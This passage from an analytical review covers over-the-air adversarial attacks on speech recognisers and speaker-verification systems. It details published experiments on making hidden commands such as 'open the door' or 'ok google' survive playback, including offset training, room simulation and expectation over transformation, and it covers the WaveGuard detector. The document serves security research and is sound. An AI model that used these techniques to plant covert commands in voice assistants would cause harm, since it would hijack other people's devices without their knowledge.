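An attacker could try to overcome the noise by turning up the volume. In the example above, another 15 decibels would lift the perturbation from 29 to 44 decibels, just above the room noise. This works only until the recording clips. A 16-bit recording can't hold a sample above 32,767. If the speech alone would reach 34,000 and the perturbation would move that to 33,700 or 34,300, the recorder stores 32,767 either way. This removes the perturbation from that sample but cuts only the top off a peak in the speech.

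In their chamber, Szurley and Kolter played adversarial speech with the target "open the door", starting with the microphone close to the loudspeaker. The recording clipped, and DeepSpeech's transcript was far from the target. As they moved the microphone away and the clipping stopped, the transcript came closer to the target. Clipping can also happen before playback. Schönherr and colleagues had to drop some examples because the added perturbation pushed samples beyond the range of the file.

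Many devices adjust the recording level with automatic gain control, which turns quiet passages up and loud ones down. At any moment, it multiplies the speech, the perturbation and the noise by the same factor, so it can't make the perturbation louder relative to the noise. But the factor changes over time, so the levels in the spectrogram rise and fall in a pattern that wasn't in the file.

Noise reduction can be more harmful to a perturbation. It estimates which parts of the sound are background and suppresses them, so it may also suppress a perturbation that resembles a steady hiss. A fixed h can't describe noise reduction, because its effect depends on the sound it receives. Smart speakers also use beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction. Szurley and Kolter left both noise reduction and beamforming out of their tests and expected them to weaken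 the attack severely.

Devices often record at 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second, and software converts the recording to the 16,000 that most recognisers take as input. The conversion removes everything above 8,000 hertz, and programs differ in how they treat frequencies just below that limit. The clocks in the player and the recorder also never run at exactly the same speed. If they differ by 50 parts per million, the recording gradually drifts out of alignment with the file, by 8 samples after ten seconds.

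Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who computes a perturbation before playback can't account for every small physical effect of this kind. That seems right, but the attacker may not need to if the most important effects are few and predictable. Timing is one of these effects, and it is unusually easy to study because the tests don't require a loudspeaker.

### Frames that start at a different sample

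A recogniser cuts the sound into frames at fixed intervals, counting from the first sample it receives. In a file test, the first frame always starts at the same point in the speech, but in a recording it starts wherever the microphone began recording. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Dörr, Markert and colleagues, 2020) shows that this difference is enough to make many attacks fail.

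They made four adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's method for a later version of DeepSpeech, which starts a new frame every 320 samples. They then put between 0 and 800 samples of silence, at most a twentieth of a second, in front of each file and gave it directly to the model. They scored the transcripts by edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to reach the target. The distance was zero with no added silence but rose to as much as 30 characters with other amounts, although the altered speech itself hadn't changed.

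Adding 320 or 640 samples of silence makes the frames fall on the same parts of the speech as before. The distance follows the same 320-sample cycle, which points clearly to the framing as the cause. The optimiser had overfitted δ to one particular division into frames. Adding 160 samples of silence also changed the features that DeepSpeech computes from each frame, and it changed them more for the adversarial recording than for the original.

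The problem also affects Lingvo, a Google recogniser with steps of 512 samples. When Dörr and colleagues repeated the test on examples published by Qin and colleagues, the distance rose and fell with a period of 512 samples. Examples built mainly to survive simulated echoes were fairly stable, while those built to be inaudible as well were more sensitive.

An attacker can't avoid the offset by careful timing. At 16,000 samples per second, sound travels only 2.1 centimetres between samples, so the attacker would need to know the distance to the microphone to within a few centimetres. They would also need to know when the recogniser starts listening, to within a fraction of a millisecond.

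The remedy is to train the perturbation on many offsets, which is a simple case of expectation over transformation. In each round, the program draws a random number R from 1 to 320, puts 320 − R zeros before the recording and R zeros after it, and calculates an update to δ. It discards the part of the update that falls on the added zeros and applies the rest. On average, 1,000 rounds cover about 306 of the 320 possible offsets.

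On files, three of the four new examples produced the exact target at every offset, and the fourth was at worst one character off. A music clip with the target "open the door" also worked at every offset.

Dörr and colleagues then played the examples in a furnished home, with the loudspeaker only 10 centimetres from the microphone. They recorded each file 20 times and averaged the edit distances. The old and new perturbations had the same loudness limit. The researchers also played and recorded the four original sentences without perturbation.

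| Start of the spoken sentence | Unaltered speech: distance from spoken text | Standard attack: distance from target | Offset-trained attack: distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "follow the instructions…" | 15.7 of 28 characters | 28.0 of 29 | 17.6 of 29 |
| "they're calling to us…" | 15.2 of 60 | 35.3 of 51 | 29.6 of 51 |
| "the shop is closed…" | 15.4 of 29 | 19.2 of 22 | 18.9 of 22 |
| "even coming down…" | 24.0 of 51 | 30.3 of 50 | 24.7 of 50 |

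Offset training brought the transcripts closer to the target in all four cases, and Dörr and colleagues call the improvement significant. However, they do not report how much the 20 recordings varied, and in the third case the difference is only 0.3 characters. An empty transcript would score 29, 51, 22 and 50 in the four cases. Compared with those scores, the standard attack achieved almost nothing for the first sentence, and both versions achieved little for the third. Even with offset training, roughly half or more of the target's characters were still wrong.

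The column for unaltered speech makes the result harder to interpret. With no attack, and at 10 centimetres, DeepSpeech got about half the characters wrong in three of the four original sentences. A recogniser that can't transcribe ordinary speech here might also fail to produce the attacker's sentence, however well the perturbation survived. Without the recordings of unaltered speech, a reader would probably have blamed the attack for the whole failure. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that offset training helps, but little evidence of how well such attacks would work on a recogniser that can transcribe ordinary speech in the room.

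More recent attacks routinely include random offsets. Liu and colleagues add up to two seconds of silence before and after their attack sound during training, and they consider it impossible to align the sound exactly with live speech.

### Which distortion does the most damage?

Chen and colleagues conclude from two sets of impulse responses that equipment matters little compared with echoes and noise. Without any training for playback, their attack succeeded in 85.3% of cases with simulated echoes, which include no equipment, and in 80.0% with measured ones, which include real loudspeakers and microphones. The two sets also come from different rooms, so this small difference doesn't isolate the effect of the equipment. Much of the measured equipment was of studio or laboratory quality, including Genelec monitors and measurement microphones, and an impulse response leaves out clipping, distortion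 and noise reduction. The finding therefore applies to good equipment at moderate volume, and a cheap portable speaker might degrade the perturbation more.

Protopopov played attacks through a JBL Go 3 speaker and recorded them with a laptop's built-in microphone. He computed the attacks on Wav2Vec2, an open speech recogniser, while simulating the equipment's frequency response, more than 700 room layouts and random time shifts. He then repeated this with each of the three simulations left out in turn. One group of attacks had no limit on audible changes, and the other had a mild penalty for them. He played each file ten times and counted only an exact transcript as a success.

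| Left out of the simulation | Word error rate against target, no penalty | Word error rate against target, with penalty | Exact matches in ten plays, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 9% | 4 |
| Frequency response | 45% | 20% | 2 |
| Time shifts | 83% | 24% | 1 |
| Room | 86% | 87% | 0 |

Leaving the room out of the simulation ruined the attack in both groups. Leaving out the time shifts did nearly as much damage in the first group and much less in the second. Leaving out the frequency response made almost no difference in the first group, which supports Chen and colleagues. In the second group, the gap between four and two successes could easily be chance. Each row in each group is based on a single altered file, so only the large differences deserve much trust. Background noise was not simulated, so the table doesn't show how much it matters compared with the other effects.

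### Detectors that use the same fragility

Defenders can use the fact that speech withstands alteration better than adversarial perturbations do. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that transcribes the incoming audio twice, once unchanged and once after a deliberate alteration. The detector flags the audio as adversarial if the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. The recogniser does not need to be retrained.

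The researchers tried five alterations. The first reduced the sampling rate to 6,000 samples per second and then restored it, the second rounded each sample to 6 bits, and the third weakened the lowest and highest frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description, either a mel spectrogram or a simple model of the human vocal tract. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an adversarial recording as "browse to evil dot com". After rounding to 6 bits, it transcribed the recording as "i'm sure i don't know what you' talking about", almost exactly what the speaker had said.

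On 100 pairs of original and adversarial recordings, the detector identified Carlini and Wagner's attack with at least 98.5% accuracy using any of the five alterations. Accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, for an untargeted attack, whose garbled transcripts stay closer to the original words. For examples that Qin and colleagues had built to survive simulated rooms, accuracy was 95% to 100%, so optimizing examples to withstand echoes evidently does little to help them withstand other kinds of change.

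These scores are for attackers who don't know about the detector. Hussain and colleagues also tested attackers who do. These attackers search for a perturbation that produces the target both before and after the alteration. Without a detector to evade, the attack needed a perturbation whose peak was 45.3 decibels below that of the speech. At −36.7 decibels, it also evaded the detector that used rounding, which then did no better than chance. Evading the detector that used the mel spectrogram required −15.1 decibels, which is about 30 decibels louder than the original attack and plainly audible.

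As with MP3 compression, a louder perturbation can survive a change that the attacker knows about. The attackers in Hussain and colleagues' study knew the exact alteration in advance. But someone who plays a file in an unfamiliar room doesn't know the impulse response, the noise or the offset, so they need one perturbation that works across the likely range of all three.

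## Tests in simulated rooms

An attacker who needs one perturbation to work in many unfamiliar rooms can't test it in all of them, but can simulate rooms on a computer. The computer calculates the impulse response of an invented room, convolves the altered file with it and gives the result to the recogniser, without anything being played aloud. Scheibler, Bezzam and Dokmanić (2017), in *Pyroomacoustics*, describe a free program for simulating rooms this way. They call experiments with real microphones the gold standard but recommend simulation for early research, when setting up equipment would limit how many ideas someone can try.

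Some papers describe tests in simulated rooms as "over the air". Chen and colleagues use the term for a study in which they simulated every transmission. Readers therefore need to check whether a test used a loudspeaker.

### Walls as mirrors

Sound that bounces off a flat wall reaches the microphone as if it came from a second loudspeaker, as far behind the wall as the real one is in front of it. The image-source method therefore replaces the walls with copies of the loudspeaker, one for each reflected path. For a path with two bounces, the method mirrors the loudspeaker in the first wall, then mirrors that copy in the second.

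Each copy adds one click to the impulse response. For a copy d metres from the microphone, whose sound has bounced g times, the click has

delay = 16,000 × d ÷ 343 samples

strength = (1 − α)^g ÷ (4πd)

where α is the fraction that the wall absorbs at each bounce. Suppose the loudspeaker and the microphone are 2 metres apart and each is 1 metre from the same wall. The copy is then 2.83 metres from the microphone. The direct sound arrives after 93 samples and the reflection after 132. If α is 0.3, the reflection is about half as strong as the direct sound.

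In a box-shaped room the copies form a regular grid, so they are easy to find. There are 1,560 copies for paths of up to ten bounces and about 11,500 for up to twenty. In rooms of other shapes, the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of bounces, and the program must also check whether anything blocks the path from each copy to the microphone.

Even in a box-shaped room, Scheibler and colleagues note, the method is accurate only for wavelengths much smaller than the reflecting surfaces, and it assumes each surface absorbs all frequencies equally. A 100-hertz tone has a wavelength of 3.4 metres, longer than most sofas, and a real curtain absorbs high frequencies much better than low ones. In the version they describe, loudspeakers and microphones also work equally well in all directions, whereas a real loudspeaker sends its high frequencies mostly forwards.

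### One perturbation for many rooms

Expectation over transformation, the usual way to prepare a perturbation for unknown rooms, comes from research on images. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make objects that an image classifier would misidentify from any angle. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the idea to rooms. In the notation used for the DeepSpeech attack, they look for the δ that minimises

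average over rooms h of loss(h ∗ (x + δ), t)

while the peak of δ stays below a ceiling. As before, t is the target phrase.

Nobody can calculate this average exactly, because the number of possible rooms is unlimited. Instead, the program picks a random room each round, calculates how changing each sample of δ would affect the loss in that room, and adjusts δ slightly. An adjustment may help in one room and hurt in others, but over thousands of rounds the peculiarities of individual rooms largely cancel out. These gradients are easy to compute because a convolution uses only multiplication and addition.

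Athalye and colleagues point out that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. In simulated views of 200 altered 3D models, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 83.4% of the time on average. They then printed two altered objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It recognised unaltered prints every time. The simulation had included lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors. Two objects are a small sample, but the results stayed fairly close to the simulation.

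### Simulated rooms without playback

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo with full-sentence targets about as long as the spoken sentences. They generated 1,000 random rooms for the optimisation and another 100 from the same distribution for testing. The program first searched for a quiet perturbation that worked in one random room. It then allowed slightly louder perturbations and continued for 4,000 rounds, counting a perturbation as successful only if it produced the target in ten random rooms.

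In the test rooms, 63% to 65% of the transcripts matched the target exactly, depending on the ceiling. Attacks made without accounting for echoes had succeeded every time on files but never worked in these rooms. When the researchers put unaltered speech through the simulated rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the sentences without a mistake, about half the rate at which it produced the attackers' target sentences.

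Listeners reported noise in all of these adversarial examples and in only 6% of the unaltered recordings. When the researchers reshaped the perturbation to hide it beneath the speech, listeners still reported noise in 83% of cases, and the attack's success rate fell to about 50%. That rate seems to cover only the 81% of examples that remained after the reshaping. If so, the attack worked for about 40% of the original set.

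Qin and colleagues give no results for real playback and write that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air". *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, a 2022 paper that reimplements the attack, describes it as robust only to room simulations. The survey by Abdullah and colleagues counts the attack as over the air in its text but as file only in its table, probably because the attack was shown to work in simulated rooms but not in real playback.

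### The same files in a simulated room and a real office

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) tested an attack in simulation and then played it in an office. The experiment used 50 audiobook recordings and four targets, the shortest of which was "please open the door". In each round of the search, a neural network generated eight new room responses, for a total of at least 40,000, and the program added faint noise and random time offsets. These variations made the perturbation about 7 decibels louder than in an ordinary attack, and the search found a working example for only 71.5% of the pairs of recording and target.

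In simulation, the average word error rate against the target was 36.5%. This figure appears to count every failed search as 100% wrong, and without the failures it comes to about 11%. The researchers then played the examples ten times each through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a desktop microphone. The error rate against the target was 94.8% at half a metre, 97.6% at 2 metres and 99.0% at 3 metres, and no transcript matched the target. (One table in the paper assigns the 94.8% to a different attack, but the text and two other tables agree that it belongs to this one.)

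Attacks not prepared for rooms scored 99% to 100% at half a metre, so the preparation made no visible difference at 3 metres. The few target words in those transcripts came from spoken sentences that happened to resemble the target. The recogniser evidently transcribed some of the speech in that office correctly, so poor recognition alone doesn't explain the failure.

Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect the loudspeaker and the microphone, which their simulation left out. Their next experiment suggests that the choice of simulated rooms also mattered. When they drew reverberation times from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and kept the same equipment, the error rate for "please open the door" fell from 95.0% to 74.8%, and 8.4% of the plays produced the exact target.

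That improvement calls for some caution because the researchers didn't know the office's reverberation time. They tried several ranges in the office and kept the one that worked best, which an attacker could rarely do. Two of the 50 recordings also worked on every play. If each recording was played ten times, those two account for 20 of the 42 successes. Ettenhofer and colleagues add that Schönherr and colleagues found the opposite, with worse results when the simulated reverberation was closer to the real room's.

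The researchers also compared newly generated responses with fixed pools of 32 and 128, using only the target "please open the door". Some pools came from a single room with different positions for the loudspeaker and microphone, while others used a different room for each response. All playback was at half a metre.

| Responses used in the search | Word error rate against target, simulated | Exact matches, simulated | Word error rate against target, played | Exact matches, played |
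|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ones every round | 10.7% | 86.2% | 94.8% | 0% |
| 32, one room | 87.2% | 14.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 32, different rooms | 82.4% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| 128, one room | 48.6% | 47.8% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 128, different rooms | 47.8% | 45.7% | 99.6% | 0% |

With a fixed pool, the optimiser fitted the perturbation to the responses in it, and the attack often failed with new ones. Pools from a single room did about as well as pools from many rooms, so the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone seem to matter more than the room's size or reverberation. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which lengthening a reflection's path by 34 centimetres turned a boost at 500 hertz into a dip. In the office, every version failed, so the pools made almost no difference.

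### Seven hundred rooms with a sofa

For the attack on Wav2Vec2 described earlier, Protopopov used the same 700-odd simulated rooms in every round. Each was a box containing a smaller box that represented a sofa, and one wall had the properties of cloth to represent a curtain. A band-pass filter before the room represented the loudspeaker, and another after it the microphone. The program added up the losses from all the rooms and accepted an attack only if the transcript matched the target in every room.

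Success in simulation was therefore 100% by design. With real playback, the best file produced the exact target in only four of ten plays (see the earlier table). Most of the target words still appeared in the transcripts, a far better result than in the office tests by Ettenhofer and colleagues, although the recogniser, target and equipment were all different. Protopopov did not hold out any simulated rooms for testing. A pool of 128 responses was too small in the earlier study, so some of the drop from 100% to 40% may come from overfitting to the 700 rooms rather than from anything missing in the simulation.

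The best file was made with a penalty for audible changes, although Protopopov had expected the penalty to weaken the attack. The program started without a penalty and raised it a step each time all the rooms matched. This file took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for the file made without a penalty, so the longer optimisation could explain the improvement as well as the penalty could.

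Protopopov also cites the attack by Ettenhofer and colleagues as successful over the air, although they report "only minimal success" in that setting.

### Learning the loudspeaker from recordings

A neural replay simulator is a network that takes an audio file and predicts what a microphone would record if someone played it. Its designers train it on audio files paired with real recordings of their playback, so they don't need to describe the room or the equipment. *An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) introduced the approach for attacks on systems that check a speaker's identity. The researchers argue that room responses mainly capture reverberation and need to be measured again for each new room. They trained the network on 39,000 pairs. They tested the attacks by playing them from one phone to another, half a metre away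 in a soundproof studio, and report considerably higher success rates with the simulator.

Wang and colleagues extended this to nine combinations of three loudspeakers and three phones, using a label to specify which combination the network should imitate. Their attack succeeds if the system accepts one person's voice as another's, which only requires a similarity score to pass a threshold. This is probably much easier than making a transcription system output a whole sentence.

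The researchers played the attacks in a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker 0.3 metres from the phone. Attacks computed with full access to the system always worked on files. After playback, they succeeded against RawNet, which works directly on the samples, in 33.5% of cases without the simulator and 66.9% with it. The 66.9% is an average over nine combinations of devices, with success rates from 40% to 84%. Against ECAPA, which uses features based on the mel scale, playback did not reduce the success rate and the simulator made no difference.

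Wang and colleagues don't report a success rate in simulation, but it was probably well above 66.9% for RawNet, because their program stopped early only when the simulated recording fooled the system. The soundproof studio removed most of the echoes and noise, so these results mainly show the effect of the equipment.

The simulator may have helped partly by making the search run longer, not only by imitating the equipment. Without it, the program stopped as soon as the file fooled RawNet, which left almost no margin for playback. Another attack in the paper used neither the simulator nor any access to RawNet. The program computed it on three other systems and stopped only when it had fooled all three. After playback, it fooled RawNet in 79.5% of cases, more than twice as often as the attack designed for RawNet, probably just because its perturbation was stronger. Running the search for the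 same number of rounds with and without the simulator would separate the two explanations.

### Rooms from the same distribution

Qin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution the room comes from, but not the exact room. Their test rooms come from that same distribution, and so do Ettenhofer and colleagues' freshly generated rooms. Such tests can reveal whether a perturbation depends on particular rooms, as they did for the fixed pools, but they can't show whether the simulated rooms resemble real ones.

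The test is circular because anything the simulator leaves out is missing from both the optimisation and the test. If the simulated loudspeakers never distort, a perturbation can pass in every room even if slight distortion would destroy it. Testing in 10,000 rooms instead of 100 would make the success rate more precise but no more realistic. For "please open the door", the success rate was 86% in this kind of test and zero in the office.

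Chen and colleagues partly avoided the problem by testing with impulse responses that other researchers had measured in real rooms. They prepared their attack on speaker recognition using 1,000 simulated rooms, white noise or both. They then tested it with 1,000 other simulated rooms, with 325 measured responses and with noise. The table gives success rates for their quietest perturbations, counting any wrong speaker as a success.

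| Preparation | Other simulated rooms | Measured room responses | White noise as strong as the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 80.0% | 1.3% |
| Simulated rooms | 100% | 99.9% | 16.7% |
| White noise | 100% | 99.8% | 89.6% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 89.4% |

The attack prepared with simulated rooms worked almost every time with the measured room responses, and so did the attack prepared with white noise and no echoes. The simulation looks realistic enough for this task, but the high success rate may show only that both attacks were stronger than the task required. A harder task, such as producing an exact sentence, would better test how realistic the simulated rooms are.

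Even measured room responses don't include distortion or noise reduction. Kamel and colleagues write that the effectiveness of attacks that model room responses, including this one, "frequently diminishes under realistic conditions".

### Changing one factor at a time

Simulation is most useful for measuring how sensitive an attack is to a single factor. Moving a microphone in a real room changes the loudness, the echoes and the balance between speech and noise at once. In a simulation, an experimenter can change the reverberation time and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues tested each version of their attack with four kinds of noise at five levels, which would have taken a lot of playback in a laboratory.

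A failure in simulation is usually stronger evidence than a success. If echoes alone defeat an attack in every simulated room, the attack is unlikely to work in a real room, which adds noise and distortion. There are exceptions, such as the ultrasound commands of DolphinAttack, which would look harmless in a simulator that ignores the microphone's effect on them.

An attack that succeeds in simulation can still fail in a real room. Furniture and people block and scatter sound, a small loudspeaker distorts at high volume, and a phone may apply automatic gain control or noise reduction. Researchers can simulate some of these effects, as Protopopov did with the sofa and the curtain. Noise reduction is harder to simulate because no fixed impulse response can represent it. A network trained on recordings from a particular phone could in principle reproduce it, but researchers would first have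 to play and record many hours of audio. Wang and colleagues used about 12.5 hours of speech to train and test their simulator.

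## Playback experiments in real rooms

In a real room, the loudspeaker, the air and the microphone distort the sound, whether or not the attacker simulated their effects. Early demonstrations showed that some attacks survive this distortion, but researchers tested too few conditions to show how often. The hidden voice commands of 2016 were noise-like sounds that a speech recogniser could transcribe but most people couldn't understand. One team computed such a command for a single loudspeaker, repeatedly playing and recording it during the search. When they tested it on the same loudspeaker, half a metre from the microphone, the recogniser recognised it in 82 of 100 plays. The test did not show whether the command would work on any other loudspeaker.

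*CommanderSong* (2018) describes commands hidden in songs. The researchers played the songs through three loudspeakers in one meeting room and recorded them with the same iPhone, always 1.5 metres away. They gave the recordings to Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for building speech recognisers. They report success rates of 60% to 96% for two commands, but don't say how many times they played each song.

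The success rate is the share of the command's words that Kaldi got right, not the share of plays that produced the whole command. One twelve-word command was "Okay google" followed by an instruction to call a nine-digit number. At a 96% success rate, Kaldi gets about one word wrong every two plays, so up to half of the calls could go to the wrong number.

### Ten plays out of ten at half a metre

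Yakura and Sakuma counted a play as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly. They attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, which Carlini and Wagner had managed to attack only by feeding it audio files directly. They used two four-second music clips, one from Bach's first cello suite and one from "To the Sky" by Owl City, which includes singing. The targets were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google".

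They prepared the perturbation for playback in three ways. A band-pass filter limited it to 1,000–4,000 hertz, the range they had found was distorted least. The search also averaged over 615 impulse responses that other researchers had measured in real rooms, again using expectation over transformation, and added white noise.

They played each file ten times in a meeting room, through a small JBL loudspeaker about 0.5 metres from the microphone. They also broadcast the same files by FM to a portable radio in the room and recorded its output. For every clip and phrase, they found a version that worked in all ten plays on both the loudspeaker and the radio. Quieter versions worked at least half the time.

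| Clip and target | Signal-to-noise ratio, version that always worked | Signal-to-noise ratio, quieter version | Quieter version, loudspeaker | Quieter version, radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB | 60% | 50% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB | 60% | 60% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB | 80% | 70% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB | 70% | 50% |
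| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB | 90% | 100% |
| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB | 90% | 70% |

The ratio compares the music with the perturbation, so at 0.2 decibels the perturbation is about as powerful as the cello. Making an attack more reliable took much more perturbation power in some cases than in others. Raising "ok google" from nine successful plays in ten to ten in ten over the loudspeaker took about four times the power with the Owl City song, while "hello world" needed hardly any more.

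For every phrase, the attack needed a quieter perturbation on the Owl City song than on the Bach clip. Yakura and Sakuma explain that singing already contains speech sounds that the attack can use, which is plausible. However, they write that the Bach examples have the larger ratios, while their tables show the opposite.

They then left out each preparation in turn, using only "hello world". Without either the filter or the noise, no version worked over the air. Without the impulse responses, the attack still worked, but only with a perturbation more than twice as powerful as the music (ratios of −4.2 and −3.8 decibels). Adding the impulse responses cut the power needed by a factor of about 22 for Bach and 36 for Owl City. Protopopov's best attack, by contrast, still produced the exact target in two of ten plays without his filter, compared with four with it. His filter passed almost everything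 a recogniser can use, whereas theirs confined the perturbation to a narrow band that small loudspeakers reproduce well.

For the listening test, 25 people recruited online heard each of the six files that had always worked. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, depending on the file, and one listener compared the sound to a bad Skype connection. Nobody heard the target phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. When given eight phrases to choose from, most said they couldn't tell which one it was. Six of the 46 guesses in the results table (13%) were right, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

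Yakura and Sakuma's listening test supports the claim that people can't make out the command, but not their broader claim that the examples are "almost unnoticeable". About half of the listeners noticed a problem with some of the files. The paper reports no answers for the unaltered music, so it is unclear how many of those listeners would have reported a problem with any online clip.

### Eighteen hours for one phrase

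Three phrases are far fewer than the 1,000 pairs of recordings and targets that Carlini and Wagner tested as files. Yakura and Sakuma acknowledge this and attribute the small number to the time playback takes. As their search went on, the perturbation grew louder and the transcripts came closer to the target. To find the quietest version that worked, they saved 500 candidates during the search and played each one ten times, pausing several seconds between plays.

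That makes 5,000 plays, or more than 18 uninterrupted hours in a quiet room, for one clip and one phrase. The six combinations in the table would take about four and a half days. Testing Carlini and Wagner's 1,000 pairs the same way would take more than two years.

The 18 hours that Abdullah and colleagues list for this attack were therefore spent playing audio, not computing. Much of that time went into measuring loudness precisely. Playing only every tenth candidate would have taken less than two hours and left time for more phrases or a second room, though the signal-to-noise ratio would have been slightly less exact.

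The search used impulse responses from public databases and no recordings from the meeting room. But the researchers chose the published examples by playing candidates in that room, so the perfect scores were measured on files already known to work there. Schönherr and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that the method requires physical access to the room where the attack takes place.

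Other researchers divided their playback time differently. Schönherr and colleagues played 20 examples five times each, for only 100 plays per condition. In Metamorph, an attack described below, the researchers played each example 100 times at each of 29 locations. A six-second example would take almost five hours to play that many times, even without pauses.

### Twenty examples in four rooms

Schönherr and colleagues wanted an attack that would work in rooms the attacker had never seen. They attacked a Kaldi recogniser, which uses a neural network to estimate which speech sound each frame contains, then searches for the most probable sentence using a model of which words tend to follow each other. While computing the perturbation, their program sampled simulated rooms from 2 to 15 metres long and wide, with reverberation times of up to one second.

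Schönherr and colleagues ran their main tests in the laboratory described earlier, with the loudspeaker and microphone about 3 metres apart. They counted an example as fully successful only if its transcript matched the target exactly, and they also reported the word error rate against the target. They varied the room's reverberation time and the length of the simulated echoes in the search, which was 512, 1,024 or 8,192 samples (32, 64 or 512 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second).

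| Reverberation time | 32 ms of simulated echo | 64 ms | 512 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% errors, 5 of 20 successful | 34.9%, 5 of 20 | 33.3%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9%, 1 of 20 | 56.4%, 2 of 20 | 42.0%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6%, 0 of 20 | 88.0%, 0 of 20 | 68.7%, 2 of 20 |

Longer simulated echoes lowered the error rate in every row, and only the longest produced any full successes at 0.65 seconds. They also made the perturbation more than 4 decibels louder and quadrupled the time needed to compute it. In the least reverberant condition, they produced two full successes and the shorter echoes produced five, but with 20 examples that difference could easily be chance. The counts are all out of 20, including a few examples that the researchers didn't play because they clipped.

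Hiding the perturbation below the threshold of hearing made the attack much less accurate. At 0.42 seconds, with the longest simulated echoes, the error rate rose from 33.3% to 69.6%, though two of the 20 examples still worked fully. Success also varied with the type of recording. With the shortest echoes and no hiding, five of 20 speech-based examples succeeded, compared with one based on music and none based on birdsong.

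Distance had a less regular effect. As it increased from 1 metre to 6, the error rate rose quickly at first. Beyond about 2 metres, it rose more slowly for the hidden perturbations and fell for the others. This may be because echoes already dominate the recording a few metres from the loudspeaker, so moving further away changes the sound less than the first metre or two does.

In three other rooms, Schönherr and colleagues also tested examples made with the longest echoes. They first left a clear path between the loudspeaker and the microphone, and then blocked it. The distances in the table come from the positions given in the paper, and the error rates are measured against the target transcription.

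| Room | Reverberation time | Distance, clear path | Clear path | Blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 0.80 s | 2.9 m | 40.0%, 2 of 20 | 71.3%, 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 0.74 s | 1.9 m | 55.3%, 1 of 20 | 62.0%, 0 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 0.64 s | 3.7 m | 74.0%, 1 of 20 | 82.7%, 1 of 20 |

The most reverberant room gave the best result, the reverse of the laboratory pattern. But the researchers changed only the reverberation in the laboratory, while these rooms also differ in size, furniture and distance. A large room spreads its echoes over more space, which leaves the direct sound relatively stronger, and the sound had the farthest to travel in the office. Either room size or distance could outweigh the difference in reverberation time.

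To block the path, the researchers put the loudspeaker on the floor under a table or, for the office, outside the room with the door open. One example still worked from outside the office. Moving the loudspeaker under the table also brought it closer to the microphone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the obstacle.

#### Generic and adapted rooms

Schönherr and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who knows the target room could do better by simulating only similar rooms. They prepared a second set of examples for the laboratory, limiting the simulated rooms to sizes and reverberation times close to the laboratory's. They used an impulse response measured there to decide when an example was finished.

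The generic examples had lower error rates than the adapted ones with all three kinds of recording: 42.2% against 65.0% for speech, 61.1% against 63.2% for music and 71.7% against 84.5% for birdsong. The researchers write that the generic version "clearly outperforms" the adapted one and conclude that attackers don't need to know the room.

The counts of full successes don't support such a strong conclusion. The generic version had five with speech, one with music and none with birdsong, while the adapted version had two with each, so both succeeded with six of 60 examples. The adaptation was also imperfect, since the simulated ceilings were 3 to 5 metres high and the real one about 2.8 metres. Because the program stopped as soon as an example worked with its test response, an easier set of rooms may have let it stop earlier, with less margin for playback. The experiment does show that a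 generic attack can do about as well as this adapted one, which is evidence against relying on an unfamiliar room for protection.

Schönherr and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are a real threat only if the system still transcribes the target text after the audio is played over the air. This leaves out attacks on uploaded files, which don't need to be played aloud. They also count only a perfect transcript as a success, and most of their own examples failed by that standard. They respond that an attacker needs just one working file and can compute many and keep the most robust. That fairly describes a patient attacker, but because the best file is selected from many, its success is a poor guide to how well a typical file works.

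### Metamorph at 29 locations

In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) tested playback over longer distances and with far more repetition. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the speaker recognition work discussed earlier.) They attacked DeepSpeech and started from 370 measured impulse responses, none from the building where they ran the tests.

Their first version only averaged over these responses. It worked almost every time within a metre, about 60% of the time at 2 metres and never beyond that. The researchers suspected that the perturbation was overfitted to particular rooms and devices. For the second version, they trained another neural network to guess, from the recogniser's input, which of 21 settings an impulse response came from, and adjusted the perturbation to make that guess harder. They also penalised perturbations whose effect changed when they added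 a little noise. The third version kept these changes but altered less of the recording, to improve the sound.

The researchers played the examples through one high-quality loudspeaker in an office building and recorded them with four phone models. With a clear path to the phone, the improved version produced the exact target every time up to 5 metres, 90% of the time at 6 and about 50% at 8. The better-sounding version succeeded more than 90% of the time up to 3 metres, but 50% at 5 and 5% at 8.

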